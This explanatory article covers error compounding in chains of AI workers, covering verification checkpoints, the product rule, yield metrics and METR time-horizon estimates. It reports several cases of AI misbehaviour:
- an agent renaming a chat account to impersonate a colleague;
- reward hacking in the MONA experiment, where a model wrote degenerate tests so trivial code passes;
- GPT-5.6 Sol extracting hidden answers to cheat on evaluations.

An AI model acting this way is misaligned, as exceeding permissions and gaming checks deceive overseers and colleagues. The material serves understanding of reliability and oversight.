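# Error accumulation in chains of AI workers and the effect of verification checkpoints

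## Chains of AI workers and the checks between them

A chain of AI workers does a long task as a sequence of short ones. A person or a program divides the task into pieces, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and computer code) does one piece, and its output becomes the input for the next. As on an assembly line, an early mistake carries over into later steps. Builders can put checks between the pieces, but checks take time and are sometimes wrong. Computer designers faced the same problem in the late 1940s, when they had to build reliable machines from rather unreliable components, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

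*OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a current system of this kind. Its planner turns a user's request into an ordered list of subtasks. A model then works through the list, calling tools and producing files. A final component combines the results into a finished product.

### A refund program in five steps

Suppose an online shop wants a program that works out refunds, and five workers build it.

The first worker writes the specification, which requires the shop to refund everything a customer paid for a returned item, including sales tax. The second writes a module, a self-contained piece of code, that takes an order number and returns the price before tax. This is reasonable because the shop has other code for tax, and the worker notes this choice in a comment deep in the file. But the summary for the next worker describes the module's output only as "the refund amount".

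The third worker has to connect the module to the shop's payment system. It reads the summary, assumes the figure already includes tax, and connects the two without adding any. The fourth tests the combined program on three orders. All three happen to be for children's books, on which the shop charges no tax, so the amounts are correct and the tests pass. The fifth writes the customer service guide. For a worked example, it runs the program on a $50 jacket sold with $5 of tax, and the program calculates a refund of $50. The worker concludes that the shop does not refund tax and states this in the guide as a rule.

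Staff who follow the guide now keep $5 that belongs to the customer, and they can cite a written policy for doing so. The fifth worker described the program accurately, but the error was made two steps earlier and no longer looks like an error by the end of the chain.

A *worker* here is anything that takes an input, does a bounded piece of work, and returns an output. It may be a single call to a model, a person, or a session of an *agent*, a model that works in a loop and chooses its own next actions. A *step* is the work given to one worker or, if the scoring is finer, the smallest unit with a right or wrong answer. Steps form a *chain* when each one's output is the next one's input, and a *handoff* is the transfer between two steps. The refund chain has five steps and four handoffs, and it goes wrong at the second handoff. Engineers use *per-step success rate* to mean the chance of doing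 a step correctly given a correct input, so the guide does not count against the fifth worker's rate.

The length of a chain is hard to measure. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, so the horizon depends on the task and not on who attempts it. An observer can count the actions in an actual run, but that number grows when things go wrong, so a run may be long because it was failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-operation task that takes eighty operations because of repeated failures.

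### Faults, errors and failures

Blame for the guide could fall on the integrator, who made the assumption, on the module's writer, who left out the one fact that would have prevented it, or on the tester, who chose three books. Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people can justifiably trust, shortens such arguments by distinguishing failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a *failure* as the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service, an *error* as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

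In the refund chain, the fault is the assumption about tax. The error is the wrong state that follows from it, first a connection that sends a pre-tax amount to the payment system and later a false rule in the guide. The failure comes when the guide reaches the staff, or when the program pays its first jacket refund, because that is when someone outside the chain first receives the wrong service. Before then, a correction takes only some work.

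The word "adjudged" matters because one can always ask for an earlier cause: why the integrator assumed what it did, why the summary was so short, why nobody asked for a longer one. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell explain in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* that the concept of a fault serves to stop this recursion, and that where it stops depends on the viewpoint. A maintenance engineer and a developer may name different causes for the same error.

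Which label applies also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the integrator is treated as a system of its own, it has already failed when it hands over a wrong program, and that program is an external fault for the tester. Mistakes generally propagate this way, with one component's failure becoming a fault for the next. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell give a similar case, in which a specifier forgets to describe a function. The written specification omits the function, so the finished system lacks it, and nobody notices until a user supplies data that calls for it.

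A fault that has not yet produced an error is *dormant*, and an error that no signal has revealed is *latent*. In the running program by itself, the bad connection is dormant as long as customers return only books, and it becomes active when the first customer returns a jacket. Testing three more book returns would therefore not have revealed the fault.

Wang and colleagues apply the same terms to AI agents and follow one real run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the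 decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the directory. The errors were an altered account and a false belief that Alex had the question. The failure was that the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and no server running. The individual steps look odd but minor, and the task failed because of how they connected.

### Checkpoints, retries and rollback

A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects a piece of work, such as a test suite, a program that checks mathematical proofs, another model, or a person. A *checkpoint* is a point in the chain where a verifier examines the work and the chain saves a state it can return to. In the older usage, from dependable computing, the word means only the saved state. For AI workers it is better to include the check in the definition, because an unchecked state may already contain an error.

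If a checkpoint follows the third step of the refund chain, the verifier reads the specification, runs a jacket order, finds $50 where the customer paid $55, and rejects the work. The chain can then *retry* the step by giving it to a worker again. It must first *roll back*, which means discarding everything since the last accepted checkpoint and resuming from there. The rollback discards one step here, but it would have discarded three if the only check had come after the guide.

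Whether a retry or restore helps depends largely on what the chain saved. If the second integrator starts from the same short summary, it may well make the same assumption, in which case the retry doesn't help. A restore brings back the bad plan along with the good work. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary integrity checks confirm that a stored item is intact, but an agent's stored item can be intact and still wrong. The summary in the refund chain is intact but misleads every reader. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety measures for agents, accordingly recommends periodic checkpoints that re-validate assumptions, which is more demanding than checking outputs.

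In conventional software, a retry sends the same request again, so the receiving system can recognise it as a duplicate. A model writes its request afresh each time, and the second version may differ from the first in wording or content. Rollback also cannot undo some effects. If the refund program has been live for a week, restoring last week's code does not correct the payments it has already made. Rollback can even do harm. Wang and colleagues cite agent frameworks in which a restored agent can repeat a payment it had already made.

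### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass wrong work, a *false accept*, or refuse correct work, a *false reject*.

| | The work is correct | The work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | The chain moves on, as it should | False accept: three book orders pass a program that underpays on jackets |
| **Verifier rejects** | False reject: a test that expects "$55.00" refuses the answer "$55" | The chain stops, as it should: a jacket order shows $50 where the customer paid $55 |

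A false reject wastes a step, and if it recurs on every attempt, it can block the chain or lead a worker to change something that was right. A false accept does no immediate harm, but it passes the error on as verified work, so later workers have less reason to check it and the eventual rollback is longer. A single accuracy figure for a verifier doesn't distinguish between these errors. Neither error rate is enough on its own, because a useless verifier can avoid all false rejects by accepting everything, or all false accepts by rejecting everything.

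A verifier's result also depends on what it compares the work with. Engineers distinguish checking a system against its specification from checking the specification itself, and they usually call the latter validation. If the first worker had written "refund the price before tax", a perfect verifier at every later step would have approved a program that refunds customers too little. Verifiers also need protection from their own faults, which is why Avižienis and colleagues call fault tolerance a recursive concept.

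### Independence

If you toss two coins, each lands heads half the time. Both land heads a quarter of the time, provided the tosses are *independent*, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the other. If you glue the coins side by side, both heads up, and toss the pair, each coin still lands heads half the time, but both now land heads half the time too, because they always match. Separate tallies for each coin would not show that the results are linked.

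Failures in a chain can depend on each other in two ways. First, a worker who receives slightly confused input is more likely to fail and to pass on something more confused still. Second, workers who do the same step side by side as a check on each other can fail together. Two integrators that read the same summary may make the same mistake about whether the amount includes tax, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. In dependable computing, faults with a common cause are called *related faults*, and the failures are called *common-mode failures* when the resulting errors are too similar for the detection mechanism to tell apart. As early as 1834, Dionysius Lardner recommended a remedy when writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine. He suggested having "separate and independent computers" do the same computation, and thought the check even more decisive if they used different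 methods.

### Why safety researchers want short steps

Dividing work among AI workers creates handoffs, which is where the refund program went wrong. One reason to divide it anyway is that a single model session can hold only a limited amount of information. Another is safety. Several AI safety researchers have proposed that a system of workers, each responsible only for its own short task, would be safer than one agent pursuing a long-term goal.

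Process-based supervision means supervising how a system works instead of scoring only its results. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea through the writer Holden Karnofsky, who credited it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and through the research organisation Ought. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) describes the fundamental problem in building such a system as reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks". A step meets this demanding standard if somebody can judge it without waiting to see how the whole project turns out.

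The most precise version of the argument concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well in a way the designers would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of them sufficient alone. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch, partly because an early step can make the evaluation of a later one unreliable.

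Ordinary training produces them because it rewards an action for what comes later. At step *i*, in state *sᵢ*, the agent learns the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*sᵢ*, *a*) + the expected sum of all later rewards,

usually with a discount on distant ones. Remove the second term and the agent gains nothing by preparing the ground for a later trick. It also gains nothing by preparing the ground for honest later work, so Farquhar and colleagues put something else in its place and maximise

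*rᴵ*(*sᵢ*, *a*) + *rᴬ*(*sᵢ*, *a*),

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. They call the method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, hence MONA. In the refund chain an overseer could give the module's writer a higher score for stating "before tax" in the summary, because the overseer can foresee that the integrator will need to know.

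The estimate must not depend on what happened afterwards. At a checkpoint, a chain may still discard a module because integration failed, but if the chain's developers use that result to set the reward for the module's writer, they restore the incentive that the method removes.

One experiment in the MONA paper uses a two-step chain. A model first writes tests for a programming problem and earns a reward if they are valid and correct. It then writes code and earns a reward if the code passes those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. Under MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

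Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does nothing against one-step hacks such as flattering the user, and that it leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer who gives the approval. It removes a reason for long schemes but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. It may also reduce performance, since an agent that learns only plans an overseer can appreciate will miss good plans that nobody understands. In January 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems that existed then and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones.

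*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) argues that when separate agents work on each small step and see little else, they have less opportunity to collude in something harmful. The paper leaves open which kinds of task are hard to divide into such small steps.

The safety case also depends on whether chains of short, separately judged steps can carry out months of engineering or research. If they can, developers can get that work done without building an agent that pursues a distant goal. If the chains break down after a few dozen steps, developers will still be under pressure to build such an agent, however good the arguments against it.

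If failures are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance of a correct final result is the product of the per-step success rates, so it falls as the chain grows. Chen and colleagues call this picture a useful null model, a baseline for comparison with real runs, and not a confirmed law. Checks and repeated steps can slow the fall, but they add work, as does every false reject. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* lists heavier monitoring and more elaborate record-keeping among the drawbacks of its own recommendations. A chain that gets the refund right by doing each step fifty times may be reliable but too expensive for the shop.

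## The product rule and rolled throughput yield

Take a chain in which every worker, given a correct input, does its step correctly 99% of the time. Out of a million runs, about 990,000 are still correct after the first step. The second worker spoils 1% of those and leaves 980,100, and the third leaves about 970,300. Every step keeps 99% of the correct runs that reach it, so the share that survives *n* steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For any per-step success rate *p*,

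chance that all *n* steps are correct = *p*ⁿ.

If steps fail independently, the chance that a run finishes without an error is the product of the success rates of its steps. This is called the *product rule*. With a 99% success rate at every step, 37% of runs get through 100 steps without an error, and raising the rate to 99.9% increases that share to 90%.

The rule also tells us how long a chain can be before its success rate drops to some level *s*. Setting *p*ⁿ = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), and therefore

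*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a chain of about 69 steps has a 50% chance of success (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.6931 / −0.01005 ≈ 69). At 99.9% per step, the chain can be about 693 steps long for the same chance of success.

### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost exactly the negative of the error rate. The 50% length is therefore about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

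| Per-step success rate | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | less than 1 |
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising single-step accuracy from 80% to 90% adds three or four steps to the 50% length, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states the length formula as its first proposition and concludes that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. For example, if a model's 50% length doubled every year, its single-step accuracy might rise from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, which would look like levelling off on a chart.

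The right-hand column is less encouraging. For nine runs in ten to succeed, the chain must be less than a sixth of the 50% length, whatever the worker's accuracy. For 99 runs in 100, it must be at most one sixty-ninth of that length, so a worker that is right 99.9% of the time can do only about ten steps.

### Yield on a production line

Manufacturers use the same multiplication. A station's *first-pass yield*, or throughput yield, is the share of units entering it that come out right without rework. *Rolled throughput yield* is the product of these figures along the line. Minitab's *What are throughput yield (YTP) and rolled throughput yield (YRT)?*, a help page for statistical software, gives the example of a label maker that starts with 1,000 labels. Printing produces 950 good labels, a first-pass yield of 95%. Laminating leaves 800 of those (84%) and cutting leaves 700 (88%). The product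 is 70%, the 700 good labels divided by the original 1,000.

The label maker throws its bad labels away. Many factories repair bad units instead, and then a count at the end of the line can mislead. Suppose a line has five stations with first-pass yields of 98, 95, 99, 97 and 96%. The rolled throughput yield is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.858.

Of every 1,000 units, about 858 go through untouched. If the staff can fix nearly everything that goes wrong, the factory may still ship 995. That 99.5% is the *final yield*, and a manager who sees only this number will not know that the staff made about 150 repairs to reach it. FIU's *Six Sigma Measurements* (2012), a set of university slides on a quality-control method, uses the industry term "hidden factory" for this repair work. iSixSigma, a website for quality engineers, treats a high total yield with a low rolled throughput yield as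 a sign of heavy rework.

The same gap can occur in a chain of AI workers. If a chain takes thirty attempts at its five steps to deliver a correct refund program, the result looks the same as if it had taken five, but it costs about six times as much. Measuring the difference requires a record of rejected attempts as well as accepted ones. ISSSP's *First Time Yield and Rolled Throughput Yield* makes the same point about factories, where someone has to track every pass when units go through a station more than once.

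There is a shortcut for calculating the rolled throughput yield. The five stations produce 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.15 defects per unit, and

exp(−defects per unit) = exp(−0.15) = 0.861,

which is close to the exact 0.858. The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events land on one unit when the average is known. If the average is λ, the chance of no events at all is exp(−λ). For a chain of 100 steps at 99%, the average is one error per run, and exp(−1) is 36.8%, against an exact 36.6%.

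The shortcut is accurate only when error rates are small. For ten steps with a 70% yield each, the exact overall yield is 2.8%, but the shortcut gives 5.0%. It also requires that defects fall on units at random, a condition listed in FIU's slides. If a batch of 1,000 units has 150 defects, all on 15 units, then 98.5% of the units are free of defects, although the average is still 0.15 defects per unit.

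### Four assumptions

The formula *p*ⁿ predicts the probability that a task of *n* steps succeeds when each step succeeds with probability *p*. It assumes that every step has to be right, steps fail independently, *p* stays constant, and nothing repairs an error. Each of these assumptions can be false in ordinary cases.

**The product rule assumes that every step is needed.** Suppose 10,000 workers each read one customer review to find what share complain about late delivery. If each worker has a 1% chance of misreading its review, the chance that all 10,000 readings are right is practically zero. But the reported share will be off by at most about one percentage point, which is good enough for most purposes.

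Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make a similar point about written text. They cite measurements suggesting that only some 5 to 10% of the words and word-pieces in a text depend on distant context, and argue that slips elsewhere, such as choosing a synonym, usually do no harm. They therefore separate *k* decisive pieces from the other *n* − *k* and give each group its own error rate:

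chance of a correct text ≈ (1 − *e*ₖₑᵧ)ᵏ × (1 − *e*ₙₒₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With 1,000 pieces and an error rate of 1% throughout, the product rule predicts a correct text about once in 23,000 attempts. If only 90 pieces matter, it predicts one 40% of the time. If the number of decisive pieces, *k*, grows in proportion to length, the chance of a correct text still declines exponentially, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that *k* grows more slowly than length or stops growing. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so their gentler curves are inferred from scattered evidence rather than fitted to data.

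**Steps fail independently.** In the label factory, each station's rate covers only labels that were still good when they arrived, so multiplying the rates gives the right answer whether or not the stations fail independently. Independence matters when someone measures a rate on single steps and then raises it to the hundredth power. Suppose a hundred copies of one model each add a page of a company's accounts to a running total, and the model makes mistakes only with an unusual number format that one company in a hundred uses. Each step is then right for 99% of companies, and so is the final total, whereas the product rule predicts 37%.

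Projecting yield from a single error rate assumes that the rate stays constant along the chain. Suppose instead that it starts near zero and climbs by 0.02 percentage points with every step. After 100 steps, about 36% of runs are correct, almost the same as with a steady 1% error rate. After 200 steps, 1.7% are correct, compared with 13% at the steady rate. Someone who tested only the first 100 steps would have had little reason to expect this difference.

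Language models can get worse in this way because they train mostly on text written by people, but in use they continue their own text, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that the extra errors it caused grew almost linearly with the length of the text, and exceeded 70% when the model always chose the most probable next word. Sinha and colleagues also saw accuracy fall during long runs of a simple addition task. Arbuzov and colleagues expect accuracy to rise for most words, because a longer context makes the next word easier to predict. Giving each worker a fresh start and a short input avoids some of this drift, provided the input is correct.

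**Nothing repairs an error.** Checkpoints exist to break this assumption. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a simple alternative with two states, in which a run is either on track or off it. At each step, a run on track goes wrong with probability *e*, and a run off track recovers with probability *r*. Over time the two flows balance, and the share of runs on track settles at

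*r* / (*e* + *r*).

If 1% of good runs go wrong at each step and 10% of bad ones recover, the share of good runs levels off at 91% and is the same after 1,000 steps as after 100. Without recovery, it would keep falling towards zero.

This is much better, but the 91% describes only a run's final state. If an error does its damage before anyone repairs it, as an underpaid refund may, the chance of avoiding damage is still *p*ⁿ.

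### LeCun's argument against language models

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, Yann LeCun (2024), a pioneer of modern machine learning, used the product rule to argue that today's language models have a flaw only a major redesign could fix. These models are *autoregressive*, meaning they write one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and base each choice on the tokens before it. In LeCun's argument, each new token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* were 1%, half of all answers would have gone wrong after 69 tokens, or about fifty words.

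LeCun acknowledged the assumption of independence. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that states it, and in the interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* he called it "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether a model might return to the truth after an error, since true statements should be common in its training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, perhaps 80% of them, but that there are too many other prompts to cover. This is a reason to expect bad answers to unusual questions, but it does not explain why a long answer to a familiar question should fail.

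As a remedy, LeCun proposes a system that works out its answer in an abstract form and improves it there before putting it into words. His view of language models had not changed by April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown University that they are not the future of AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

The usual reply is that models can correct themselves. In *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed to "inner monologue", the working that a model writes out before its final answer. Arbuzov and colleagues credit this reply to the writer Gwern. A model can write a wrong result in its working and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer rises after the mistake and falls after the correction, but it could not fall if errors only accumulated.

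*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that a model cannot roll back an early error. This is true in the narrow sense that a model cannot delete a token it has written. But it can write that the earlier line was wrong, and a text that contains both a mistake and its correction may still be a correct answer. In LeCun's picture, such a text never left the smaller tree. The formula can allow for this if *e* counts only errors the model never recovers from, but then nobody can estimate *e* by counting visible errors, and there is little reason to expect it to be constant.

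Self-correction has limits too. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that a long output drifts away from the training data, so the model has less and less to guide it. As an example, he had OpenAI's GPT-4 play chess and told it to analyse the position, suggest three legal moves, choose one and check that it was legal. It played well until deep into the game, when it lost track of the pieces, suggested three illegal moves and approved the one it chose. The move and its check shared a mistake, as two integrators with the same summary can, but one game by an old model is little evidence of how often this happens.

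Success on a long task does not settle the dispute either. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in one answer and be right at least 80% of the time. Under the product rule, this is roughly one unrepaired error in 10,000 additions. The model may have made very few mistakes, or it may have made more and fixed them, and we cannot tell which from the success rate alone.

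Miranda proposes comparing success rates across many lengths. The curve should fall exponentially towards zero without recovery, but fall more slowly or level off with enough recovery. The test would compare models working with and without a strict verifier, such as the proof checker Lean. Miranda published the proposal in May 2026 without any results.

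## Exponential decay fitted to agents' success rates

Part of the data for Miranda's comparison already exists. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has run more than thirty models on tasks of very different lengths. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A person needs three seconds for one of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, and 56 minutes for another, writing a program that converts data from one format to another using examples of both. The longest takes about 30 hours.

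To get these times, METR paid professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on which one very slow attempt has little influence. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate. They then ran each agent about eight times on each task, counted every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

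chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *h* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the agent's 50% *time horizon*. The number *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is called *log-logistic* because it is a logistic S-curve when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Between those releases, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

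A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it publishes its estimates, reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

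The human hours also measure how long a task takes a newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new problem.

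### A constant hazard rate

The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live and machines last. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. If the rate is *λ*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

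*S*(*t*) = exp(−*λt*).

This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. The *half-life*, the task length at which the chance of survival is one half, equals 0.693/*λ*. Under this model, it is the same as the 50% time horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in Ord's data, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a hazard of about 1.2% per minute.

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's example is an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, which has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. As with chains of steps, the horizon for any other success rate *p* is the half-life multiplied by ln(*p*)/ln(0.5):

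| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5 seconds |

A factor of 70 is about six doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, an agent that succeeds at hour-long tasks 99% of the time should arrive about three and a half years after one that succeeds at them half the time.

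METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon at 15 minutes, while the constant-hazard model predicted 19. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard makes them three times shorter. If noise were the only cause of the difference, some models should have had ratios below three.

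The slope of METR's curves implies the same factor. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which means that each doubling cuts the odds of success by about 45%. Going from 80% success (odds of four to one) to 50% (even odds) therefore takes 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five in length.

Human success rates departed further from the model. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also offered a more mundane explanation, that the graph pools people of different ability and the most able account for most of the successes on long tasks.

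The human figures are a weak standard of comparison. METR paid its testers for up to eight hours per task, but the payment scheme rewarded giving up early and moving on to another task. Kwa and colleagues therefore consider the human horizon of 1.5 hours artificially low.

### Hazard rates that fall with length

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The *Weibull* curve,

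*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*),

has a scale *s* and a shape *k*. If *k* is 1, it is the exponential curve again. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with length, as it does for machine parts that wear out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls. At a *k* of 0.6, for example, it drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports Hamilton's estimates of *k* as about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit.

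Newer models had a longer scale *s* but about the same shape *k*. With the same shape, a longer scale lengthens the horizon at every success rate by the same factor. This agrees with Kwa and colleagues' finding that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same pace, every 207 and 204 days respectively.

A low *k* is an advantage on long tasks and a disadvantage on short ones. Take three workers that all have a 50% horizon of one hour:

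| Shape *k* | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.6 (many of the models) | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 31% |

Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard curve even if the hazard within each task is constant. A falling curve therefore does not prove that an agent becomes more dependable as it works.

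### The 99% horizon of one agent

Much practical work requires at least 99% success, so a 50% success rate is useless for it. GPT-5 shows how much the 99% horizon depends on the choice of curve. In August 2025, METR estimated the model's horizon at 137 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as relayed on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

The exponential curve has one parameter, so the 50% horizon fixes it completely. The Weibull and log-logistic curves have two parameters each and can pass through both points, which requires a *k* of 0.67 for the Weibull and a *β* of 0.81 for the log-logistic. Solving *S*(*t*) = 0.99 then gives

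- exponential: 137 × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5) = 2.0 minutes;
- log-logistic: 137 × 99^(−1/0.81) = 0.49 minutes, or 29 seconds;
- Weibull: 137 × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/0.67) = 0.24 minutes, or 14 seconds.

The exponential curve also puts the 80% horizon at 44 minutes, well above METR's 25, so its two-minute estimate of the 99% horizon is probably too optimistic. The log-logistic and Weibull estimates differ by a factor of two here because both curves have to pass through the same two points. Ord reports a factor of 20, using curves fitted to results on the tasks themselves, which don't have to agree at 80%. Lowering the Weibull's *k* from 0.67 to 0.6 while keeping the 50% horizon would also halve GPT-5's 99% horizon, from 14 seconds to seven.

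Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing any data, but concludes that nobody knows which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". The Weibull gives strange results when extrapolated far enough. For a person with a *k* of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it predicts a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds.

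METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

The shape of the curve also affects how much a chain gains or loses from short steps. Suppose a developer divides a 137-minute task into ten equal pieces, gives each to a fresh copy of GPT-5, and checks nothing. With a constant hazard, each piece succeeds 93% of the time and the whole chain 50%, the same as a single agent doing the whole task. Under the Weibull and log-logistic curves, a 14-minute task succeeds only 86 or 87% of the time, and ten in a row succeed 22 to 24% of the time. Dividing the task then loses more than half of the successes, and checks between the pieces have to recover them.

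This calculation assumes that the pieces resemble METR's tasks of the same length and fail independently. If the pieces of an easy task are all easy, the loss is smaller.

### Horizons in late 2026

METR's time horizon estimates have become longer and less certain. Early in 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. Most results fell within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026). In February it put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over one hour for 80%, a ratio of almost 14 to 1. A constant hazard would give a ratio of three to one. After METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, the 50% figure was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained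 that could establish an upper limit.

In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The automatic scoring was a verifier, so a run that succeeds this way is a false accept. The model's estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating runs, and METR did not consider any of these figures reliable.

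METR published its next update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The new set includes much longer tasks, and horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach a given task length 22 months after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, but about three years after it under a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6.

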